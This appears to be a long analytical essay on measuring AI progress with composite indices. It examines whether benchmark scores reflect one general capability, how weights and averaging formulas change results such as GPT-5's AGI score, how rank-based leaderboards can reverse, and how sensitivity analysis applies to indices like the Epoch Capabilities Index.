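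The human comparison is the best part of this plan. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of adults at reasoning but only 20% at learning. Someone who defines AGI by the median human, as Thompson does, can see that it passes on reasoning and fails on learning. Someone with a higher standard can apply that standard to the same results. Averaging the two figures would give 57.5%, which describes neither ability. However, the comparison can't show further improvement once a system beats everyone in the sample, and moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th may not be the same gain as moving from the 89th to the 99th.

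Burnell and Kelly propose no overall score in their announcement and don't explain why. They may not have been ready for one. They said the largest gaps in testing were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities. An average taken before those tests existed would have left out half the abilities on their list or relied on poor evidence for them.

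A defender of totals can answer that each of the ten abilities is already a summary. DeepMind's list, for example, has a single entry for memory, which covers both storing and retrieving information. A single memory score would hide the difference between GPT-5's storage and retrieval results on the AGI score, just as the total does. Publishing ten numbers still requires deciding what to combine and how.

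Profiles also can't always put models in order. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the AGI score, so it ranks higher under any set of weights. But Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index without coming first on most of its tests, and a buyer who cared mostly about a test it didn't lead could reasonably have chosen a rival. How often profiles leave the order unclear depends on how closely models' abilities are correlated. If a model that is good at one thing is nearly always good at the rest, a profile of ten scores adds little information to a single score.

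## Whether AI ability is one quantity

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* covers 17 benchmarks and measures how similarly each pair ranks the models tested on both. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median is only a little higher for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for pairs in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test (0.68).

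The ECI relies on this agreement, because it predicts all of a model's scores from one capability. But several abilities can rise together without being the same thing. If that has happened in AI, the ECI combines several abilities, and its value depends heavily on which tests Epoch AI includes.

### What a dominant factor is

Researchers usually study this question with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are ten benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of 0.73, the first component captures (1 + 9 × 0.73) ÷ 10, or 76%, of the variance. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture 10%. Factor analysis works similarly but first excludes the variation specific to each benchmark,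 so its percentages are shares of a smaller total.

A dominant first component doesn't prove a single cause. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can similarly make AI models' benchmark scores correlate. Suppose date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, and the remaining variance is unrelated from one benchmark to another. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.6, and the first component captures 64% of the variance. Yet a model that beat its contemporaries on one benchmark would be no more likely to beat them on another.

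The 60% is realistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on five well-known benchmarks. Krakauer also points out that models, unlike people, aren't a natural population. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train it on much the same internet text as their rivals use, and work towards benchmarks they already know.

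Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests correlate and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain the correlation. Others replied that the tests would correlate anyway if each drew on many small processes and any two tests shared some of them. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Nearly everyone accepts that AI models show the pattern, but its cause is much harder to establish.

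### Taking out size and date

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested for a general factor using 591 models and 12 tests. The factor they found accounted for about 66% of the variance in the tests. It also accounted for 94% of the variance in the total score, compared with a percentage in the mid to high 80s for people. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than intelligence. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the principal components of a table of scores to predict how models would do on other tasks.

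Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objected that the dominant factor in such studies was partly a stand-in for model size. Kearns tested this on 19 groups of reasoning problems by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its size. Krakauer subtracted the score expected for a model's release date instead. Zhu (2026) did the same in *One Capability or Many?*, using 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and 96 versions of leading models, where the same model at different effort settings counted as different versions.

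| Study | Variable removed | Measure of agreement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Mean correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Most of the agreement between tests remains after accounting for size and date. With five unrelated tests, Krakauer's 90% would have fallen to well below half. So a model that is ahead of others of its age or size on one test tends to be ahead on the rest. How much date explains is uncertain, because Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models and the 95% interval around Zhu's 15-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

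The adjustment may also remove too much. Zhu notes that later models are better, so subtracting the effect of date also subtracts real progress. An index that compares 2023 with 2026 should measure this shared rise. A buyer choosing between two models from the same month can ignore it and needs to know only whether the agreement that remains after the adjustment is strong.

The percentages depend on the method. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds, the dominant factor split into two of similar size, with 41% and 37% of the common variance, whether or not the analysis took account of model size. In Zhu's data, the same kind of conversion raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. A figure such as 75% therefore describes a particular table and method, not AI in general.

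### One factor, two or several

Researchers often decide how many factors to keep with parallel analysis, which discards any factor no larger than those found in tables of random data of the same size. It usually supports keeping only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Zhu also kept one, because the second factor explained only as much variance as 0.91 average benchmarks, below the 1.57 required.

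A small second factor can still be useful. Zhu hid four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, one at a time, and predicted each from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This modest improvement depends on the method, since the plain average predicted better under methods based on decision trees, though those were less accurate overall. This test can disagree with a test of whether the factor is distinguishable from chance, because a table of 96 rows is too small to distinguish a weak factor from chance but large enough to show that it slightly improves predictions.

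Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that two numbers per model worked best for predicting missing benchmark scores. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the others, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's scores to within about four points. These errors are small compared with the gap between models released two years apart, but larger than many gaps between current rivals.

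Most of this research uses total scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions in six benchmarks. The researchers preferred a structure with one general factor, closely tied to model size, and a separate factor for each benchmark. They call a single factor "untenable", though it predicted answers fairly well. Given one right answer and one wrong answer not used to fit it, it assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the fuller structure.

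Hardy and colleagues also found that models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the one specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. This is better evidence for separate abilities than a count of factors, because a single quantity can't go up and down at once. However, the comparison used existing models, which may have differed in other ways.

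The separate factors matter most at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor alone, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. A general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but still be a poor guide to which is best.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure called the effective number of dimensions. It ranges from 1, if all the tests agree perfectly, to the number of tests, if they are unrelated. On a set of 12 benchmarks, it was 2.1 for all 295 models but 4.8 for the better-performing half. Wang also made 500 random splits of the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, and in 92% of the splits a different model came first in each set.

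Part of this is unavoidable, because luck accounts for more of the score differences among models of nearly equal ability, and Wang's measure counts luck as extra dimensions. The pattern also reversed on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI, where the effective number of dimensions was 7.1 for 49 models and 5.7 for the better ones. So the number of abilities isn't necessarily higher among the best models, but a general factor estimated from all models is less informative about them.

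### General capability and "Claudiness"

The ECI's prediction errors also suggest a second quantity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single capability number. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the method's predictive accuracy, because it was fitted to the same scores it was predicting.

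The remaining errors, or residuals, followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into code and Google into handling images.

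Greg Burnham named this pattern in Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best score from any reasoning setting. He converted the scores to log-odds, filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and then ran a principal component analysis.

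The first component captured about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it was close to a plain average. The second was only borderline larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. These were its main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
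|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, for its general level, it is good at multi-step computer work and poor at vision and advanced maths. Burnham couldn't see what these traits had in common until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

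The result could partly reflect how Burnham filled in missing scores. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, filling its missing scores from theirs will make the family look more uniform than it is. But a related pattern appears without any filled-in scores, both in the ECI residuals and in Epoch AI's subject indexes, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra in software engineering but not in mathematics.

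Burnham asks why the first component is so large and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Removing the effects of date or size doesn't distinguish them either, because a rich developer can improve everything at once and beat its contemporaries across the board.

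The second component is slight evidence that AI abilities rise together because developers work on many of them at once, rather than because they share one underlying ability. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training may still improve other skills.

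The difference matters most when people use the ECI to predict performance on new tasks. In a deep world, a record score is a good reason to expect strong performance on a task that no developer has trained for. In a contingent world, it shows only that developers have worked hard on many things, and progress stays broad only while they can afford to continue. Burnham suggests testing which world we are in by giving models an unusual benchmark they can't have been trained on and checking whether their scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

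### Why people don't fit on the same line

Even if one number described models well, it might not describe people. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy, and crowd workers averaged 77% on the first version. GPQA's science questions are too hard for nearly everyone outside the field. Highly educated people from other fields got 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, doing better on GPQA than on ARC-AGI.

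Suppose a model scores 30% on ARC-AGI and 60% on GPQA, and a group of people scores higher than the model on ARC-AGI but lower on GPQA. In the ECI formula, the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, so whichever has the higher capability should score higher on both. No pair of capability numbers can reproduce these results, even if the benchmarks' difficulties or slopes are changed.

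The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the *Rosetta Stone* table as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people got a higher capability estimate than experts. Experts had mostly taken science tests, while average people had mostly taken common-sense tests on which models did badly. The fit therefore assigned the common-sense tests a high difficulty, and passing them raised average people's estimate a lot.

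Removing eight benchmarks put the human groups in a sensible order and placed experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But those eight included tests on which people had done especially well compared with machines. The lab's conclusion that models passed experts in 2025 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests. The lab also warns that reaching an expert's score doesn't mean a model can do an expert's job.

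### Four axes

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on whether the weighted sum of its abilities exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. A strong ability can still make up for a weak one within a benchmark, but a test-taker can now be good at ARC-AGI and bad at GPQA. The lab named the four abilities after the tests that define them most clearly.

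| Axis | Some of the tests that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
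| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but recent models haven't taken the main tests |

The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. The logarithm of the probability it assigned to those scores was about 1,000 points higher, roughly 30 times the standard error, so chance can't explain the difference. But the test included people and the puzzles that people find easy, where a single axis is bound to fail, so it doesn't show how much better four axes would be for ranking AI models alone.

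The choice of these particular axes is much less secure. Scores filled only 6% of the table, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights explained them equally well. Repeated runs of the first version settled on two different sets of axes. The lab then added a firm rule, for example that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The runs still disagreed until the lab also assumed, unless the data showed otherwise, that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

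Both assumptions are reasonable, and together they improved the predictions. But a version with only three axes still produced two answers under the same assumptions. There is good evidence that describing people and models together takes more than one axis, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four axes or that one of them is "fluid intelligence".

The position of people on the axes is even less certain. The table above follows six of the lab's ten runs. The other four used the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human groups differently, mostly lower on agentic capabilities. In those four runs, models were about to pass every human group on agentic work but were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The two sets of runs therefore give different answers on whether AI has overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles.

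### What would settle it

Models' results on individual questions would help researchers tell real abilities from luck. Suppose Claude models beat the ECI's prediction on a random half of the tasks in a coding benchmark. If they beat it by a similar margin on the other half, luck in the choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation. If they also did so on a different coding benchmark, researchers would have good evidence of a separate coding ability. Many benchmarks publish only total scores, so outside researchers can't compare the two halves.

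Rerunning old benchmarks on new models would fill a large gap in the table. The eight tests that most clearly define the lab's legacy axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the apparent human lead on that axis may be out of date. Current models would probably score close to 100% on most of these tests, so the results would do little to distinguish between them. But a low score on an old and supposedly easy test would be strong evidence of a separate ability.

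Human scores need the most work. Most groups in the lab's first comparison had only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, tools and rewards. The average human score on VPCT came from three volunteers, and the skilled generalist score on one maths benchmark came from a single computer science student. Google DeepMind's plan to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults would be a big improvement, especially if each person attempted puzzles, science questions and computer tasks. Researchers could then check whether abilities that correlate across models also correlate across people.

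## Whether the result survives other weights and formulas

The robustness step in making an index checks how much the total depends on the builder's choices, such as the weights and formula. Anyone with the component scores can do it. The AGI score suits this check well because Hendrycks and colleagues published results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in all ten domains, from general knowledge to speed. GPT-5 earned 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30% of the marks available in each domain, an average of 57%.

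### Random weights

Suppose nobody knows the right weights, and every set of ten weights that adds up to 100% is equally good. A program can draw such a set by dividing the range from 0% to 100% at nine random points and using the lengths of the ten pieces as weights. Most of the sets are lopsided, and on average the largest weight is about 29% and the smallest about 1%.

Over many draws, GPT-5's average total is still 57%, because the draws favour no domain. The spread around that average depends on how uneven the domain scores are:

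standard deviation of the total = standard deviation of the domain scores ÷ √(number of domains + 1)

GPT-5's ten scores have a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 31.3 points. Dividing 31.3 by √11 gives the standard deviation of the weighted average, 9.4 points, so about nine in ten draws of the weights put GPT-5 between 42% and 72%. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives an average of 27% and a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

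GPT-5 never scores below GPT-4, whatever the weights, because it did at least as well in every domain, a relationship called dominance. Across the draws, its lead averages 30 points, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The lead shrinks to zero only if memory storage, memory retrieval and speed get all the weight. With other weights, however, GPT-5's score could easily have been 50% or 65% instead of 57%.

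These draws may be too extreme, since nobody would seriously give speed 29% and reasoning 1%. A milder test averages each random set of weights with equal weights, so that every domain keeps at least 5%. This halves the standard deviation to 4.7 points. Even someone who thinks equal weights are roughly right can say only that GPT-5 scored between about 50% and 65%.

Dominance is also much less likely between two rivals than between models released more than two years apart. Suppose a rival matched GPT-5 in seven domains but scored 70 instead of 100 in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 90 instead of 0 in memory storage. With equal weights it would score 60%, three points more than GPT-5. It would stay ahead as long as three times the weight on storage exceeded the combined weight on the two domains where it trailed. That happens in only 56% of random draws of the weights, so the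 three-point lead would be very weak evidence of which model was better.

### Weight and influence

Equal weights don't give components equal influence on the index. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) defines a component's influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the component and the index have a straight-line relationship, this share is the square of their correlation.

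They imagine a university dean who rates lecturers on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each a third of the weight. In one version of the example, the three are unrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these two, which must be a slip, because the shares of unrelated indicators add up to 100%.)

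In another version, the dean has rescaled the three indicators to have the same variance, but lecturers who do well at teaching also tend to do more administration (a correlation of 0.7). Teaching and administration each have an influence of 66%, and publications only 23%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the correlated indicators account for some of the same variance. Teaching therefore counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula appears to treat them equally.

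Paruolo and colleagues found the same mismatch in real indices. In the Times Higher Education university ranking of 2008, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence. They also looked for weights that would produce the influence the builders had intended. In most of their six cases, no set of positive weights would have worked because of how the indicators were correlated. The builders would have had to change the indicators or the formula.

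The domains of the AGI score contributed very unequally to the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reasoning contributed seven points, while storage, retrieval and speed, which together have 30% of the weight, contributed none. Each domain's influence across AI models in general is unknown, because estimating it would take scores for many more than two models.

Normalisation can change an indicator's influence even if its weight stays the same. Artificial Analysis divides by 2,000 when it converts Elo ratings for the Intelligence Index, so a lead of 100 rating points on its test of business projects adds 0.75 points to the total. It could reasonably have subtracted 1,000 and divided by 1,000 instead. The same lead would then have added 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between the top two models when version 5 launched.

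### Averages that punish weakness

The geometric mean lets high scores offset low ones less than the arithmetic mean (the plain average) does, and the harmonic mean allows even less offsetting. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a very low score, which has a very large reciprocal, pulls the result down sharply.

The OECD handbook compares a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The uneven country's geometric mean is 2.14 and its harmonic mean is 1.31, while the even country gets 6 under every formula. The choice of formula also affects how much a country gains by improving a score. Raising one of the uneven country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the even country's scores from 6 to 7 increases its geometric mean by only 4%.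 A government or AI developer that wanted a higher geometric mean would therefore have a strong reason to work on its weakest area.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is how an AGI score should behave. In people, for example, poor working memory limits reasoning. The paper therefore replaces the plain average of the ten domains with the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

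generalised mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati doesn't choose one value. The measure is the average of the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. These are the published figures, which use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

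| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage should make its mean zero. The table has 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.0001%. This floor has a large effect on the means, although Fourati describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. With the final domain scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is 15% with Fourati's floor, 39% with a floor of 1%, and 8% with one a thousand times smaller than Fourati's. Raising the floor to 1% would also lift the overall measure from 23% to 36%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory storage precisely enough to choose between a score of 0.0001% and one of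 1%.

The measure also exaggerates the value of raising a score from zero. Fourati imagines a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a long-term memory storage score of 30%. The plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while Fourati's measure would jump from 23% to 54%. Such a large jump is right if memory storage is the bottleneck, but storage can't be a bottleneck for everything, because GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics, reading and writing without it.

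A deaf adult with full marks in every domain except hearing would score 90% on the plain average, which seems about right, and 25% on the geometric mean with Fourati's floor, which is absurd. A missing ability should lower the score more when more tasks need it. Most jobs that last for weeks require a worker to remember what happened earlier, and many require no hearing, so a formula shouldn't treat a zero in memory and a zero in hearing alike.

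The result also depends on how finely the builder divides the abilities, because a longer list of narrow abilities gives every model more chances of scoring zero. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's zero for adaptation would lower its reasoning score from 70% to 19% if a weighted geometric mean replaced the sum within that domain.

Fourati's outside evidence is weak. Fourati notes that GPT-5 models scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24% than to 58%, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. But 10% on one test needn't mean the same as 10% on another, and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different formula. Fourati's advice to publish both the plain average and the stricter measure is better supported, because a large difference between them shows that a model's abilities are very uneven.

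### How a weak model can change the leader

Some benchmark collections combine rankings instead of scores. This avoids putting different units on a common scale, but it creates a new problem. Often, a model gets one point for every other model it beats on each benchmark. Suppose four models are tested on seven benchmarks, with results taken from an OECD handbook example about countries.

| Model | Rank on benchmarks 1–3 | Rank on benchmarks 4–5 | Rank on benchmarks 6–7 | Points | Points without D |
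|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | – |

Model D is last overall and loses to A on every benchmark, but removing it reverses the order of the other three, from A, B, C to C, B, A. A loses the seven points it earned by beating D, while B loses five and C loses three. Dropping a benchmark can also change the ranking. Without benchmark 7, A would lose three points and B none, so B would lead 12 to 10.

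Adding a model can reverse the order of two others in rankings of real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and shortness of answers. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

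A majority vote avoids the problem, because whether A beats B on most measures doesn't depend on D. But majority results can be circular. On questions of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid making one voter a dictator.

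Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, took the top fifth of the models in each of eleven rank-based collections and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would reorder them. In more than half of the collections, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the list or more.

The researchers used a different test for seven collections that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which squeezes the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order. This has the same effect on the average as lowering the task's weight. The most disruptive mixture of correct and random answers they found reversed the order of only 12% of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, but 54% on the much more varied OpenLLM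 leaderboard. Collections with more varied tasks had less stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.96 across all the averaged collections, including three built for comparison.

Those are worst cases, in which nearly all the answers to a task could be random. When at least half the answers to every task had to stay correct, the reversals on OpenLLM fell to 13%. But the trade-off is hard to escape, because the ranking depends on the weights unless every task puts the models in the same order. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose ten very different domains, so an AGI score will often be poor at separating two close rivals. A set of nearly identical coding tests would rank them more reliably but measure much less.

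Gordienko and colleagues, in the more recent paper, are more optimistic. They point out that Arrow's proof assumes any combination of rankings can occur, whereas rankings on real measures follow patterns. On questions about ageing, for instance, three different models came first for accuracy, speed and shortness, but one version of GPT-4 was never last. A compromise candidate like this prevents majority preferences from going in a circle, and majority voting ranked it first. In tests with small groups of models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when all three measures were of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases when one measure of accuracy was combined with speed and shortness.

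They advise checking for a consistent ranking before publishing one. If there isn't one, the builder can look for a model that beats every other model or, failing that, publish a shortlist. Of 80 data sets from another collection, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a clear winner but no full ranking. This procedure is sensible for helping people choose a model, but it can't measure progress because a majority vote ignores how far one model leads another.

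### Which choice matters most

Changing the weights and the formula separately can miss the effect of changing both together. Suppose the AGI score treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability, as older versions of CHC theory did, and gave GPT-5 20% for it, the average of its two scores.

| | Ten domains | Nine domains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 61% |
| Geometric mean (no floor) | 0% | 54% |

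Merging the domains adds four points to a plain average, but it adds 54 to a geometric mean because it removes the only zero. The effect of one choice depends on the other, so there is no simple answer to which matters more.

Statisticians handle this with sensitivity measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The four totals average 43% and have a variance of 622.5. The row averages, 59% and 27%, have a variance of 256, so the formula alone accounts for 256 ÷ 622.5, or 41%, of the total variance. The column averages are 28.5% and 57.5%, so by the same calculation the number of domains alone accounts for 34%. These shares are called first-order effects. The remaining 25% is an interaction, which appears only when both choices change. Adding the interaction to each first-order effect gives the total effect, which is 66% for the formula and 59% for the number of domains.

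The OECD handbook applies the same method to the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index. It begins by varying one choice at a time. These are some of the resulting ranks among 23 countries:

| Country | Equal weights, plain average | Expert weights, plain average | Equal weights, geometric mean | Equal weights, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
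| South Korea | 5 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Belgium | 14 | 13 | 9 | 17 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 23 | 20 | 22 |

South Korea moves the most. The experts gave high weights to university enrolment and technology exports, where it did well. But its internet figure was 4.8, compared with 200.2 for Finland, and a weakness that large greatly lowers a geometric mean. Pairwise comparison counts how many indicators favour each country over each of the others, so a huge deficit counts the same as a small one.

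The handbook then varies everything at once in an uncertainty analysis. For each run, a computer randomly picks one of three normalisation methods, one of three weighting methods, one of three formulas and one of 20 experts. It also randomly leaves out an indicator in some runs. Over many runs, countries moved an average of almost three places from their original rank, and in some runs the average was as high as nine. Countries in the middle of the table moved most, and those at the top and bottom moved much less. The handbook concludes that if experts disagree this much about how to build the index, it isn't a robust measure of technological achievement.

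Sobol's measures show which disagreements cause the movement. In a second analysis, the authors included 72 countries, some with missing data, and assumed that everyone had agreed on a plain average.

| Choice | First-order effect | Total effect | First-order effect, plain average only | Total effect, plain average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 25% | 43% | – | – |
| Leaving out an indicator | 15% | 44% | 14% | 21% |
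| Which expert sets the weights | 7% | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| Weighting method | 4% | 33% | 21% | 62% |
| Normalisation | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Filling in missing data | – | – | 0% | 1% |

In the first analysis, the choices individually explain only half of the variance, and interactions between them explain the rest. For example, one weighting method gives each country its most favorable weights, so the choice of expert has no effect under that method. An index builder who varied only the weighting method would see an effect of just 4%, conclude that the method hardly mattered, and miss an effect of 33%.

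Once everyone agrees to use the plain average, the rankings become much more stable, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the weights. The paper therefore recommends agreeing on the formula first. For the AGI score, this means deciding whether strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another before debating whether memory should have a weight of 20% or 30%.

### What the makers of AI gauges publish

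Outsiders can run some of these tests on AI gauges, but it depends on what the makers have released.

| Gauge | What its makers have published about robustness | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 90% intervals, a comparison of two curve shapes, and separate versions for mathematics and software | How the order changes with the subject |
| AGI score | An acknowledgement that other weights could be reasonable, with all the domain scores | Any weights or formula, for two models |
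| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | The weights, the scores on each test, and the effect of replacing some of the AI graders | Any weights or formula, for current models |
| Thompson's countdown | A log of readings and reasons | Whether similar news moved it by similar amounts |
| AI Safety Clock | Five settings and some of the reasons, without weights | Very little |

The intervals around ECI scores come closest to an uncertainty analysis, but they don't account for the choice of benchmarks, which can change which model ranks first. Epoch AI could repeat the fit many times, leaving out a random tenth of the benchmarks each time, and publish how often each model ranked first.

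Artificial Analysis could do something similar even more easily, since its index is a weighted average. Free software for such tests exists, for example Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), which calculates how varied a collection's tasks are and how unstable its ranking is. A buyer would learn more from the percentage of random weightings that keep the top model in first place than from a one-point lead.

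## Whether the numbers agree with anything outside themselves

Robustness tests compare an index only with other versions of itself, so a model could rank first under every possible weighting and still be bad at the job it was bought for. Validation compares the index with evidence from outside it. A measure of AI progress should agree with other measures, predict what models can do, and have an end point that corresponds to something real, as 100 on the Celsius scale corresponds to the boiling point of water.

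### Two models on four gauges

| Gauge | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Distance left after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's countdown | 48% | 88% (his reading for o3) | 12 points |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% | 43 points |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 76 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 | 150 | No end point |

All four measures rank the later model higher, which is a minimal requirement. The three percentages differ by a factor of six on the distance to AGI.

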